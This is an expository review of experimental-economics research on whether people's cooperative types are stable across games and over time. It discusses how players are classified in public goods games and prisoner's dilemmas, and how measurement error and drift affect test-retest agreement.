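# Whether cooperative types are stable across public goods games and prisoner's dilemmas

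## The games, the types and what it means for a type to be stable

In a social dilemma, each person earns more by not cooperating, but all earn more if all cooperate. Economists and psychologists study these dilemmas by having people play short games for real money. Two standard games are the public goods game, in which a group shares the proceeds of a common pot, and the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose to cooperate or defect. Experimenters sort players into types by how they play.

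Suppose Anna contributes as much in a public goods game as the others in her group do on average. An experimenter would call her a conditional cooperator. A week later she plays a prisoner's dilemma with a stranger, who cooperates. Anna can cooperate too or defect for a larger payment. If she is a conditional cooperator across games, she should cooperate, but if the label describes only how she behaves in public goods games, her earlier play is a poor guide to what she will do now.

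### The public goods game

*Public Goods* (Ledyard 1993), a survey of the early experiments, starts with a very simple public goods game. Four students sit at a table with $5 each. Without talking, each puts anything from $0 to $5 into an envelope. The experimenter adds up the contributions, doubles the total and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they gave. If everyone gives $5, the pot of $20 becomes $40 and each student leaves with $10. If nobody gives, each leaves with $5.

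Each dollar put in the envelope becomes two, but the student who gave it gets back only 50 cents, and the other three share the remaining $1.50. If one student keeps the whole $5 while the others give everything, that student takes home $12.50 and the three givers get $7.50 each. Whatever the others do, a student who cares only about his or her own money does best by giving nothing.

Those 50 cents are the marginal per capita return, which is what a player gets back from each unit he or she puts into the shared pot. It equals the multiplier divided by the number of players, here 2/4 = 0.5. The game is a social dilemma whenever this return lies below 1, so that giving costs the giver something, and above 1/n in a group of n people, so that giving still benefits the group. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used a return of 0.4 in groups of four,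 with 20 tokens for each player. If g is a player's contribution, player i earns

20 − gᵢ + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄).

Each token contributed therefore costs the contributor a net 0.6 tokens and pays the group 1.6 in total. If all four players contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. A player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything earns 44.

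Real players contribute more than selfishness predicts and less than would be best for the group. In a game like the one with the envelopes, Ledyard expects total contributions of $8 to $12 out of a possible $20, with some people giving nothing, some giving everything and some in between. The size of the return also matters. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, varied the return separately from the number of players and found that larger groups captured less of the available gain when the return fell as the group grew.

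### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a binary dilemma, a game with only two choices. Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, ran one with a sample of the Norwegian public. With Anna in one of the two seats, the payoffs in kroner are these:

| | Stranger cooperates | Stranger defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna cooperates** | Anna 800, stranger 800 | Anna 0, stranger 1,200 |
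| **Anna defects** | Anna 1,200, stranger 0 | Anna 400, stranger 400 |

In either column, cooperating costs Anna 400 kroner and gives the stranger 800 more. The stranger faces the same payoffs, so two selfish players both defect and get 400 each, when they could have had 800 each by cooperating.

The Norwegian players did not know each other's choices. In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player chooses first and the other, the second mover, responds to that choice. Even with the same payoffs, the two players now have to reason differently. A selfish second mover always defects, which earns 1,200 instead of 800 if the first mover cooperated and 400 instead of 0 if the first mover defected. A selfish first mover has to guess how the second mover will respond. Suppose that second movers always answer defection with defection, and answer cooperation with cooperation with probability p. Then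 cooperating first earns 800p on average, and defecting first earns 400. If p is above one half, even a selfish first mover should cooperate.

This makes a first mover's cooperation hard to read: it may be goodwill or it may be a bet. The second mover has no bet to make. In the language of *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games*, he or she faces no "strategic uncertainty" within the round. Fischbacher and colleagues built the same asymmetry into their public goods game. Three players choose at once, and the fourth decides after learning what the three gave on average. Zero is the selfish choice for the fourth player at every average. For the other three it need not be, since a selfish player may give in the hope that the fourth will follow. A fair test of Anna therefore has her moving last in both games, so that her beliefs about other people drop out.

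### Three types

A second mover in the prisoner's dilemma faces a partner who has either cooperated or defected. A conditional cooperator copies the partner's move, a free-rider always defects, and an unconditional cooperator always cooperates. The remaining pattern, cooperating only with defectors, has no label. In the public goods game, players choose how much to give, so a conditional cooperator gives more when others give more, a free-rider never gives, and an unconditional cooperator gives regardless of what others give. Some papers use "selfish type" for the free-rider and "altruist" for the unconditional cooperator.

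*Separating conditional and unconditional cooperation in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma game* gives an everyday example of conditional cooperation, in which a colleague invites a scientist to join a project. The scientist is much more willing if the colleague has put real work into earlier joint projects, and much less willing if the colleague is known for leaving the work to others. In the laboratory, Clark and Sefton (2001), in *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the first mover's choice influenced cooperation more than repetition, money incentives, country or gender did. Fischbacher and colleagues sorted 44 Zurich students by how they said they would respond to the others' contributions, and found that half were conditional cooperators and about 30% were free-riders.

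### Four meanings of "stable"

The most literal meaning of stability is label stability: a person gets the same type in two games or on two occasions. For example, Anna's label is stable if she is a conditional cooperator in both the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma.

Rank-order stability, by contrast, means that if Anna is more cooperative than someone else in one game, she is also more cooperative than that person in the other, even if everyone's behaviour shifts. Suppose four people each play both games ten times, always moving last and after the others have cooperated. The numbers are invented and show how often each person cooperated in return.

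| | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| David | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Carla | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Anna | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Ben | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Suppose the experimenter classifies anyone who reciprocates at least five times as a conditional cooperator and everyone else as a free-rider. There are then three conditional cooperators in the public goods game but only one in the prisoner's dilemma. Carla and Anna change type, although the order of the four people is the same in both columns. The order can also change while types stay the same. If Carla had reciprocated nine times in the prisoner's dilemma, she would have remained a conditional cooperator but overtaken David.

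Economists often mean a third thing, a stable social preference parameter, which is the weight a person places on another's payoff relative to their own, estimated from choices. A person with a fixed weight can still be labelled differently in different games. Suppose Anna values money that goes to someone who has cooperated at 40% of money in her own pocket, and money that goes to a defector at nothing. In the game with the envelopes, after the others have contributed, giving a dollar costs her 50 cents and brings them $1.50, which she values at 60 cents, so she gives. In the Norwegian prisoner's dilemma, returning the stranger's cooperation costs her 400 kroner and brings the stranger 800, which she values at only 320, so she defects. An experimenter would record a conditional cooperator in the first game and a free-rider in the second, although Anna weighs other people's payoffs the same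 way in both.

Actual preferences are surely less tidy than a single percentage, but we can test the example's implication that people should switch when the payoffs give them reason to. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (2022), subjects played eight sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Few second movers were conditional cooperators in all eight. Conditional cooperation was more common when the second mover gained less from defecting and the first mover lost more, which is the direction that fixed weights predict.

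Finally, "stable" can refer to behaviour over time. Anna's contributions can change while the rule she follows stays the same. If she matches her group, and the group's average falls from 10 tokens to 4 over several rounds, her own contribution also falls from 10 to 4, but her type has not changed. Fischbacher and colleagues explain the usual decline of contributions in repeated games in a similar way. Free-riders give nothing and most conditional cooperators give a little less than the others do, so the average falls even though everyone's rule stays the same. That explanation assumes that the rules do not change with experience. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, tracked people's rules over repeated play and found that a significant fraction of conditional cooperators became free-riders. The opposite change was rare. So Anna's contributions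 could fall because her group gave less or because she stopped being a conditional cooperator, and we could not tell which from her contributions alone.

### Trait or response to the situation

On one view, prosociality is a trait: some people are more willing than others to give something up for someone else's benefit, and this willingness persists from game to game and from month to month. Reigstad and colleagues call this trait the "cooperative phenotype" and base their case on positive correlations between games. On the other view, cooperation is a response to context, such as the payoffs, the number of people involved and what the others have just done. Observations outside the laboratory give this view some support. According to *Observational evidence that economic reciprocity pervades self-organized food co-operatives*, members of food clubs had a usual type, yet many alternated from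 one order to the next, and even those who mostly received help sometimes gave it.

The trait and context views conflict less than they seem to. Someone who thinks cooperation is a trait can accept that Carla and Anna change labels, as long as the four people stay in the same order. Those who emphasize context can accept that order but add that it doesn't show whether Anna will cooperate with a particular stranger at particular stakes. The two sides disagree about how much of Anna's next choice could be predicted from knowing Anna, and how much from knowing the game.

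Psychologists debated a similar question for decades. From Hartshorne and May's studies of schoolchildren in 1928 onwards, researchers had assumed that a person with more of a trait, such as conscientiousness, would show more of it than other people in many kinds of situation. Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* reviewed the evidence and challenged this assumption. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) recounts that correlations between a person's behaviour in one situation and in another were no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match. The most talkative person at a party is unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar. Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single acts are noisy and that researchers should add up many of them. Fleeson averaged people's ratings of their own behaviour, made several times a day, and found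 that averages from different weeks correlated at around 0.9. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) granted that averages are stable but objected that averaging throws away the interesting part. Two people may be equally aggressive overall while one bullies those beneath him and is friendly to those above him, and the other does the opposite. If each keeps to his pattern, that pattern is as much a part of his personality as the average is.

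Conditional cooperation, or "cooperates if others do", describes how a person's behaviour varies with the situation. If Anna cooperates on Monday and defects on Tuesday, that counts against her having a stable type only if the others behaved alike on both days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) discusses the work of the philosopher John Doris, who distinguishes stability from consistency. A trait is stable if it shows itself repeatedly in similar situations, and consistent if it shows itself across very different ones. Doris accepted that people have stable dispositions within narrow situations, but doubted that most people have consistent moral traits. In his terms, retesting Anna in a public goods game measures stability, and moving her to a prisoner's dilemma measures consistency.

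Epstein's reply also applies to the experiments. Researchers usually assign a type from one session of one game, so it is closer to a single act than to a weekly average. If people's types match only weakly across two games, there may be no trait, or each game may measure the trait badly.

### What depends on the answer

Experimenters often type people in one game to explain or predict what they do in another. Fischbacher and colleagues typed people in a public goods game by asking how much they would contribute at every possible average contribution by others, which takes 21 answers. A second mover in a prisoner's dilemma needs to give only two. The shorter test can replace the longer one if people's labels are stable across the two games, which Eichenseer and Moser (2020) tested in *Conditional cooperation* by having the same people play both. The prisoner's dilemma identified conditional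 cooperators well but was an imperfect tool for identifying the selfish types of the public goods game. A researcher could therefore use it to recruit conditional cooperators for a public goods experiment, but should not assume that everyone it classifies as selfish would give nothing to a group.

Other uses don't require the same label in both games. Picking out the most cooperative third of a class only requires that ranks carry over. Someone who knows the payoffs of both games could in principle predict a change of label from a stable preference weight, as with Anna and her 40%. Theoretical modelling is the most demanding use. Reigstad and colleagues observe that models built on such experiments implicitly assume that the results hold for human behaviour in general. A preference weight is of little use to those models if economists have to estimate it again for each game.

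## Sorting players into types within one game

An experimenter has to assign a player a type in one game before testing whether the player keeps it in another. Most experimenters use either the procedure that Fischbacher and colleagues introduced for the public goods game or three questions about a prisoner's dilemma. With either method, players say what they would do in situations that may never arise, and the experimenter decides which answers indicate which type.

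### The contribution table

The 44 Zurich students first read the rules of the public goods game and correctly answered ten questions about it. Each student then chose an unconditional contribution of 0 to 20 tokens and filled in a contribution table, without knowing what anyone else had chosen. The table listed the 21 possible average contributions of the other three members, from 0 to 20 in whole tokens, and the student entered how much he or she would give in each case. Economists call this the strategy method, in which people state in advance their response to every possible choice by the others. Reinhard Selten introduced it in 1967.

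Fischbacher and colleagues made sure that any entry in the table could count, so that generous entries could cost players money. After everyone had finished, a participant threw a four-sided die to pick one member of each group. That member's contribution came from the table, and the other three gave their unconditional contributions. Suppose the unconditional contributions are 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens, and the die picks the fourth member. The first three average 6, so the fourth gives the amount in his or her table for an average of 6. If that is 5, the fourth member contributes 5 instead of 10. The pot then holds 4 + 6 + 8 + 5 = 23 tokens, everyone receives 0.4 × 23 = 9.2 from it, and the fourth member ends with 20 − 5 + 9.2 = 24.2.

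Nobody knew beforehand whose table would count or which row of it, so it made sense to fill in each row as if it were the real one. The students also knew they would play only once, so nobody could give to build a reputation.

### Preferences and beliefs

A player's unconditional contribution is not enough to determine their type. Suppose Anna always wants to match the others but expects them to give nothing, while Ben wants to give nothing whatever they do. Both make an unconditional contribution of zero, but their tables differ. Each row specifies what the others have given, so Anna's pessimism doesn't affect her entries. She enters 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20, while Ben enters zero in every row.

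A selfish player may also give in the hope that the fourth member will follow, though with these payoffs he usually loses by doing so. Each extra token he gives raises the average of the first three members by a third of a token. If the fourth member matches the average exactly, the pot grows by 1⅓ tokens, and the selfish player gets back 0.4 × 1⅓, or about 0.53, for the token he gave up. He gains only if the fourth member adds more than 4.5 tokens for each one-token rise in the average. Some players may expect roughly that response, or may not have done the calculation.

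In Zurich, the 13 students whose tables contained only zeros made an average unconditional contribution of 2.0 tokens, compared with 8.4 among the conditional cooperators, so the two measures broadly agree. But the free-riders' contributions had a standard deviation of 5.3, which is only possible if at least one of them gave 15 tokens or more. An experimenter who looked only at unconditional contributions would have counted that student among the most generous.

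All this takes for granted that people understand what the table asks, which some experimenters doubt.

### What the Zurich students entered

Of the 22 conditional cooperators, only four matched the others exactly in every row. Most of the rest gave somewhat less than the others, and only 11.9% of the conditional cooperators' entries were above the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues describe this as conditional cooperation "with a self-serving bias". Another six students, or 14%, had hump-shaped tables. On average, they nearly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less and less as the others gave more. Later researchers often call them triangle cooperators. Of the remaining three students, one promised a single token whatever the others gave, and two had tables with no obvious pattern.

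These percentages are rough because they come from only 44 people. The procedure mattered more, and researchers at other laboratories soon adopted it, though they did not all interpret the tables in the same way.

### Rules for reading a table

Under the original rule, a free-rider contributes zero at all 21 possible averages of the others' contributions. A conditional cooperator contributes more as the others' average rises. If the rise is uneven, Spearman's rank correlation between the average and the player's contribution must be positive and significant at the 1% level. This correlation compares the order of two sets of numbers and equals 1 if a higher average always goes with a higher contribution. Fischbacher and colleagues identified the hump-shaped contribution tables by eye.

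Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation: review and refinement*, gathered 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and found that researchers had not always classified players by the same criteria. They proposed a mechanical rule. A player is a conditional cooperator if the entries in their table never fall and rise at least once, or if the Pearson correlation between the entries and the others' average contribution is at least 0.5. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the entries follow a straight line. A player is still a free-rider only if all 21 entries are zero. An unconditional cooperator gives the same positive amount in every row, and a triangle cooperator's entries rise and then fall. When Thöni and Volk applied the rule to all 17 studies, the Zurich findings largely held. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, free-riding was frequent,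 and unconditional cooperation was very rare.

The two rules require similar correlations for a full table of 21 rows, where a rank correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant at the 1% level and Thöni and Volk's threshold is 0.5. With 11 rows, the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.75, while their threshold would stay the same. More importantly, both rules rely on a correlation, which shows whether contributions rise but not by how much. If Anna divided every entry in her table by four, her correlation would still be exactly 1.

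Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2018), in *Identifying discrete behavioural types*, instead grouped players by the amounts in their tables. They pooled 551 tables from six experiments in Switzerland, Russia, the United Kingdom and France, all with the same payoffs as in Zurich. They measured the difference between two players by adding up the gaps between the players' contributions in each of the 21 rows. Anna, who matches exactly, and Ben, who gives nothing, are 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 tokens apart. They then used hierarchical clustering, which starts with every table in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the variation within groups.

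Stopping at four groups gave them these types:

| Type | Typical table | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strong conditional cooperator | Matches the others about one for one | 38.8% |
| Own-maximiser | Gives nothing, or very little | 25.8% |
| Weak conditional cooperator | Gives about one token for every two | 18.9% |
| Various | No single pattern | 16.5% |

If the merging stops one step earlier, a fifth group separates from the "various" group. It contains the 4.7% of players who give most or all of their tokens regardless of what others give.

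The four clusters include no separate group for hump-shaped tables. Of the 39 players the original rule classed as hump-shaped, 25 were on average closer to some other type than to one another. Fallucchi and colleagues scored each player from −1 to 1 by how much closer the player was to members of the same type than to members of the nearest other type. The average score was 0.17 under the original rule and 0.40 with the four clusters. This comparison is biased towards the clusters, because the score uses the same distance measure that produced them.

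Neither rule uses the unconditional contributions, so they offer a more independent check. Under the original rule, conditional cooperators, hump-shaped players and the leftover group all gave between 8.6 and 9.8 tokens on average, with no significant differences. With the clusters, weak conditional cooperators gave 8.2 and strong ones 10.0, which is the expected order, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.088). So the best reason to separate weak from strong cooperators is still that giving half as much as others is different from matching them.

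### One table, two labels

Suppose Elena, another player, fills in her table like this:

| Others' average | 0–10 | 11–12 | 13–14 | 15–16 | 17–18 | 19–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena gives | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

One player gives nothing unless the others contribute more than half their tokens on average, and she gives a quarter of hers if they give everything. Her 21 entries add up to 30 tokens, compared with 210 for someone who matches the others' average exactly.

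Elena's rank correlation is 0.92, far above what the original rule requires, so she is a conditional cooperator. She also counts as one under Thöni and Volk's rule, because the contributions in her table never fall and her Pearson correlation is 0.90.

Clustering gives a different answer. A player's cluster depends on who else is in the data, so the *Online appendix for Identifying discrete behavioural types* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2018) also gives fixed cut-offs that approximate the clusters. Anyone within 61 tokens of exact matching is a strong conditional cooperator, and anyone within 31 tokens of all zeros is an own-maximiser. Elena is 180 tokens from exact matching and 30 from all zeros, so she is an own-maximiser, like Ben. If she had given two more tokens over the whole table, she would have been a weak conditional cooperator.

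Other researchers define free-riders differently. *No association between genetic variants in MAOA, OXTR, and AVPR1a and cooperative strategies* classifies anyone who never gives more than 4 of 20 tokens as a free-rider. Elena gives as many as 5, so she is not one by that definition. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) takes the stricter view that people who consistently give less than others should not count as cooperators. Under its scheme Elena is a free-rider, on the border between the "unconditional" and "conditional" types because her highest contribution is exactly a quarter of her tokens.

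People like Elena are common enough to change the totals. Among the 551 players, 87 were free-riders under the original rule and 142 were own-maximisers after clustering. The additional 55 had been classed as conditional cooperators (24), hump-shaped players (18) or others (13). When Fallucchi and colleagues used k-means, a common alternative clustering method, the number of own-maximisers rose to 184. In the Hungarian survey used in *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game*, 6.8% of 265 respondents were free-riders under the original rule and 24.2% under the new scheme. The respondents earned no money for their answers, so neither figure is a good estimate of how many Hungarians free-ride, but the gap comes entirely from the classification rules.

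The right label for Elena depends on its purpose. If the aim is to find out whether anyone cares about more than their own payoff, she is not a free-rider, because a purely selfish player who understood the game would enter zero in every row. If the aim is to predict how much a group will raise, she belongs much closer to Ben than to Anna. A third approach matches players to the profiles a model predicts across three payoff structures, so it needs more than one table from each person.

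### Three questions about a prisoner's dilemma

The shorter method leaves far less room to dispute the rule. Eichenseer and Moser used it with 232 Americans recruited online. Two players each choose to send or keep. If both send, each gets 20 points, and if both keep, each gets 10. If only one sends, the sender gets nothing and the keeper gets 30. Each point was worth five US cents.

Every participant said what they would do as the first mover, as the second mover if the first mover sent, and as the second mover if the first mover kept. A random draw then assigned the roles, so any of the three answers could affect someone's earnings. Experimenters ignore the first-mover answer when they assign types because it depends partly on beliefs. The other two answers form a contribution table with two rows. Each row has two possible answers, so there are four strategies.

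Fallucchi, Marietta Leina and Quercia (2026), in *Validating a survey measure of conditional cooperation*, used the same three questions with 259 students in Verona, for higher stakes. The two samples divided as follows:

| If the first mover cooperates | If the first mover defects | Type | Americans online | Verona students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Defect | Conditional cooperator | 57.8% | 78.0% |
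| Defect | Defect | Free-rider | 33.6% | 18.5% |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Unconditional cooperator | 4.7% | 2.3% |
| Defect | Cooperate | Mismatcher | 3.9% | 1.2% |

Eichenseer and Moser call people who show the pattern in the last row "mismatchers". The pattern has no obvious motive, but it helps estimate how many people answered at random. Someone answering at random would be a mismatcher a quarter of the time. So even if every mismatcher was guessing, only about 16% of the Americans and 5% of the Verona students answered at random.

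Differences in payoffs may explain more of the gap in conditional cooperation between the samples than differences in the people. In Verona, a second mover who returned the first mover's cooperation gave up €4 and the first mover gained €15, or €3.75 for each euro given up. In the American experiment, the second mover gave up 10 points and the first mover gained 20, or only 2 points for each point given up.

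### Twenty-one chances to give

The table makes it easy to classify people as cooperators. It gives them 21 chances to contribute, in steps as small as one token, and under Thöni and Volk's rule a single token can be enough. Someone who enters 20 zeros and then promises one token if everybody else gives everything counts as a conditional cooperator, because the entries never fall and they rise once. That promise costs 0.6 tokens, and only in the least likely row.

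In the prisoner's dilemma, players have to cooperate fully or not at all. Elena would like to give a quarter of what a full cooperator gives, so she would probably give nothing. She would then be classified as a free-rider in the prisoner's dilemma and, under either of the correlation rules, as a conditional cooperator in the public goods game, even though her preferences are the same in both.

More rows also give players more chances to slip. Suppose a free-rider enters a nonzero amount, by mistake or on a whim, once in every 50 entries. The chance of completing 21 rows without a slip is 0.98²¹, or about 65%, compared with 96% for two rows. About a third of such free-riders would therefore be misclassified in the 21-row table, though most would be classified as triangle cooperators or left unclassified rather than counted as conditional cooperators.

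The same 232 Americans who answered the three questions also filled in a contribution table. Eichenseer and Moser classified 13.8% of them as free-riders in the table under Thöni and Volk's rule and 18.5% with clustering, compared with 33.6% in the prisoner's dilemma. Classifying the tables leniently would lower the free-rider count, and so would misunderstanding, if confused players fill in tables that happen to look cooperative. Clustering treats very small contributions more strictly, but it closes only about a quarter of the gap.

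The all-or-nothing choice cannot separate someone who matches every token from someone who would rather give 12 out of 20 but rounds up. It also covers only the two extremes, a partner who has cooperated completely and one who has not cooperated at all. A player with a hump-shaped table, who matches the others up to 10 tokens and then tapers off to zero, gives nothing at either extreme. If the same pattern carried over to the prisoner's dilemma, the experimenter would record a free-rider and miss the contributions in between.

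## Checking that a type repeats when the same game is played again

If Anna gets one label in a public goods game and another in a prisoner's dilemma, the change of game may not be the reason. She might also have got a different label if she had filled in the same contribution table twice. Experimenters therefore need to check how often labels repeat in the same game before they compare labels from different games. If people get the same label in the same game only two times out of three, we shouldn't expect their labels from two different games to match more often than that.

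### How error hides a correlation

The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. The rest is error. Suppose Anna's score in each game is her true cooperativeness in that game plus a random error, and that the errors in the two games are unrelated. The errors spread people's scores out more widely, but they don't make the scores in the two games rise and fall together any more than before, so the correlation shrinks. Charles Spearman published the formula in 1904:

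observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability in game 1 × reliability in game 2).

If the true correlation is 0.5 and both reliabilities are 0.6, the researcher will observe a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.3. Even a perfect correlation would show up as only 0.6. A researcher who knows the reliabilities can recover the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of their product.

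The simplest way to estimate reliability is to have the same people play the same game twice and correlate the results. This works only if their cooperativeness does not change in between and nothing else links the two results.

The second condition fails in most repeated public goods games. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025) had 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages play ten rounds for a total worth two to six days' income. Groups of five stayed together, and contributors got back 0.4 of each token they gave, as in Zurich. The correlation between people's contributions in different rounds was about 0.55 to 0.75. This doesn't by itself show that types repeat, because players saw their group's result after every round. A conditional cooperator in a generous group keeps giving a lot and one in a stingy group keeps giving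 little, so contributions would correlate strongly across rounds even if both people followed the same rule.

The groups did have a large influence. Papamichalis and colleagues estimate that when the others in a group gave one lempira more in one round, a player gave about one more in the next. Groups in which about 60% of members contributed more than average early on were very likely to end with high contributions. Over the ten rounds, the average contribution fell from just over 7 of 12 lempiras to about 6, and the number of people giving nothing rose from 165 to 224. An experimenter can't tell from contributions alone how many of those extra 59 had become free-riders, and would have to ask for people's full strategies more than once to find out.

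### The same table months later

Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok (2012), in *Temporal stability and psychological foundations of cooperation preferences*, ran the Zurich procedure three times with the same students: at the start of the study, after two and a half months and after five months. Seventy-two students came to the first two sessions, and 68 of them came to all three. They knew from the start that the three experiments would be identical and that the groups would be newly drawn each time.

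The mix of types hardly changed across the three sessions. Between 56% and 60% of the students were conditional cooperators each time, and between 19% and 25% were free-riders. Individual students' types were much less stable. About two thirds kept their label from one session to the next, and exactly half of the 68 had the same label all three times. Of all the students, 35% were always conditional cooperators, 10% were always free-riders and 4% were always in the leftover category.

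Two thirds is less impressive than it sounds, because when most people are conditional cooperators, many labels will match by luck. With the shares that Volk and colleagues found in the first two sessions, 43% of students would have kept their label if everyone had drawn one at random. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

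kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here 63.9% of the students kept their label, so kappa is (0.639 − 0.431) / (1 − 0.431), or about 0.37.

*Preferences and perceptions in Provision and Maintenance public goods* (Gächter, Kölle and Quercia, 2022) retested 119 Nottingham students after four months. They did not know in advance that they would repeat the same experiment. Of these students, 65 played the usual game. The other 54 played a version with the same payoffs in which 80 tokens already lay in the pot and each player could take out up to 20. In the usual game 66% kept their type, against 46% expected by chance, and in the taking version 59% did, against 35%. Kappa works out at about 0.37 in both. Again the overall shares of the types did not change significantly.

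A person's table can predict their later behaviour more reliably than it predicts their later type label. Gächter and colleagues had another 116 students fill in a table and, five months later, make a single contribution without knowing what the others gave. The students also said how much they expected the others to give on average. The predicted contribution was the entry in the student's old table for that expectation. The median and the most common difference between predicted and actual contributions were both zero. Many students evidently kept roughly the same rule for five months, although others departed far from it.

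### What error alone would produce

Labels can change this often without anyone changing type. Suppose 70 conditional cooperators and 30 free-riders play repeatedly and never change type, but each person has a one-in-five chance of getting the wrong label each time. A person gets the same label twice if both labels are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so 68% will keep their label from one session to the next. By the same reasoning, 52% will have the same label three times running and 33% five times running.

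The first two figures are close to those of Volk and colleagues. *Strategic behavior and learning in repeated voluntary-contribution experiments* (Muller, Sefton and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which sixty people played a public goods game with two stages of giving five times in one session, stating their strategies in advance each time. According to Volk and colleagues, 66.7% stayed in the same category from one game to the next, and 37% did so across all five games.

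If types instead changed, and everyone had a one-in-three chance of leaving their type before each new game regardless of what they did earlier, only about 20% (0.667⁴) would have kept one type through all five games. The observed 37% fits fixed types with noisy labels better. It would also fit a mixture of people who keep their type and people who often switch, which is how Volk and colleagues interpret their results.

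Each type's switching rate can also mislead. In the imaginary group, 62 people count as conditional cooperators in the first session and 38 as free-riders. At the second session, 16 people move in each direction, which is 26% of the conditional cooperators but 42% of the free-riders. Free-riders look less stable only because there are fewer of them. Volk and colleagues were surprised that more than half of their free-riders changed type between the first two sessions, compared with about a quarter of the conditional cooperators, but at least part of that gap arises because their sample had fewer free-riders.

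Labeling errors also limit what a comparison between two games can show. If labels are wrong one time in five in both games, people whose type carries over perfectly will still get matching labels only 68% of the time. Combining several games should reduce the error, so a score based on several games is more likely to repeat. Reigstad and colleagues tested this kind of score for stability over time in Norway and the United States.

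### Telling error from drift

The direction in which people change type helps separate random error from real change. When the same error affects both sessions, about as many people move from conditional cooperator to free-rider as move back, and the overall shares stay the same. If people are drifting towards free-riding, most of those who change type become free-riders, and the share of free-riders grows. If types are fixed and errors are random, people's labels should match as often after five months as after two and a half, while gradual change should make them match less often as the gap between sessions grows.

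By the first test, the students in Volk and colleagues' study were not drifting towards free-riding. Across the two intervals, 6 moves went from conditional cooperator to free-rider and 11 went the other way, a split that chance would often produce. The second test is less clear. Kappa was 0.37 and 0.46 for the two shorter intervals and 0.29 over the full five months. If all the disagreement came from gradual change, we would expect a kappa of roughly 0.37 × 0.46 = 0.17 over the full period, and if it all came from error, about the same value as for the shorter intervals. The observed 0.29 lies between these, so a few students may really have changed, but 68 people are too few to be sure.

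The changes that Muller and colleagues observed also went in both directions, but first-stage contributions fell overall, by about 7% per game. In a working paper of the same title, Muller, Sefton and colleagues (2005) call this decline "erratic" because people's changes of strategy sometimes raised their contributions and sometimes lowered them. Earlier choices still helped predict later ones. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* reports that 69% of those who cooperated conditionally in any of the first four games did so again in the fifth.

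### Conditional cooperators who become free-riders

Other experiments do show drift. *Selfish in the End?* (Brosig, Riechmann and Weimann, 2007) reports an experiment in which the same people played the same games three times, a month apart, including sequential prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperation declined over time. Volk and colleagues report that 43% of the players responded the same way all three times, and that all of these players were selfish. If the changes were due to errors that affected everyone equally, some conditional cooperators would have been consistent too, unless there were very few to begin with.

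Andreozzi and colleagues measured the types of 134 players in Trento in each of ten periods. Players had 100 tokens each and could send a partner 0, 50 or 100, which the experimenters tripled. In each period, every player had a randomly drawn partner and said how much they would send in reply to each of the three amounts. Only 26% gave the same three replies in all ten periods. Andreozzi and colleagues call a player stable if the player's type in the first period was also their most common type in the last five. By that standard, 27 of the 35 players who began as free-riders were stable, but only 16 of the 54 who began by matching their partner exactly were.

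That contrast is somewhat overstated, because a player who went from matching exactly to giving slightly less also counts as unstable. The shift was still clearly toward free-riding. The number of exact matchers fell and the number of free-riders rose by a corresponding amount, while the other patterns stayed about as common. If the early cooperators had been answering at random, the disorderly patterns should have declined instead.

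Andreozzi and colleagues tested whether conditional cooperators give up because they discover how many of their partners are free-riders. In half of the sessions, they told first movers exactly how their partner would have replied to each amount. Cooperation declined no faster in those sessions. Players' expectations about others mattered, but after allowing for them, the odds that a player would choose a conditionally cooperative strategy still fell by about 16% per period. Players may have slowly realized that free-riding paid better, or some may have cooperated early because they might meet the same people again and stopped as the end approached.

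In *The Dynamics of Individual Preferences in Repeated Public Good Experiments*, Sass and Weimann (2012) had people in Magdeburg fill in contribution tables once a week, up to four times. To keep them from learning about other players or building a reputation, Sass and Weimann withheld all results and payments until people left the study and never put the same two people in a group twice. After three weeks, 7 of the 27 initial conditional cooperators had become free-riders. Among the 24 people who stayed for a fourth week, 5 of the 14 initial conditional cooperators had. The contributions of those who became free-riders fell gradually, and their tables were orderly from the start, so Sass and Weimann doubt that they had misunderstood the game and then suddenly worked it out.

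In the same study, at least 29 of 48 people (60%) kept the same label in all three weeks, compared with half over five months in the study by Volk and colleagues. The higher share may be partly due to a looser definition, since anyone who never gave more than €2 out of €10 counted as a free-rider. The study also shows that the percentage who keep their label doesn't measure drift, because a group can have fairly stable labels and still become less cooperative if nearly all the changes go the same way.

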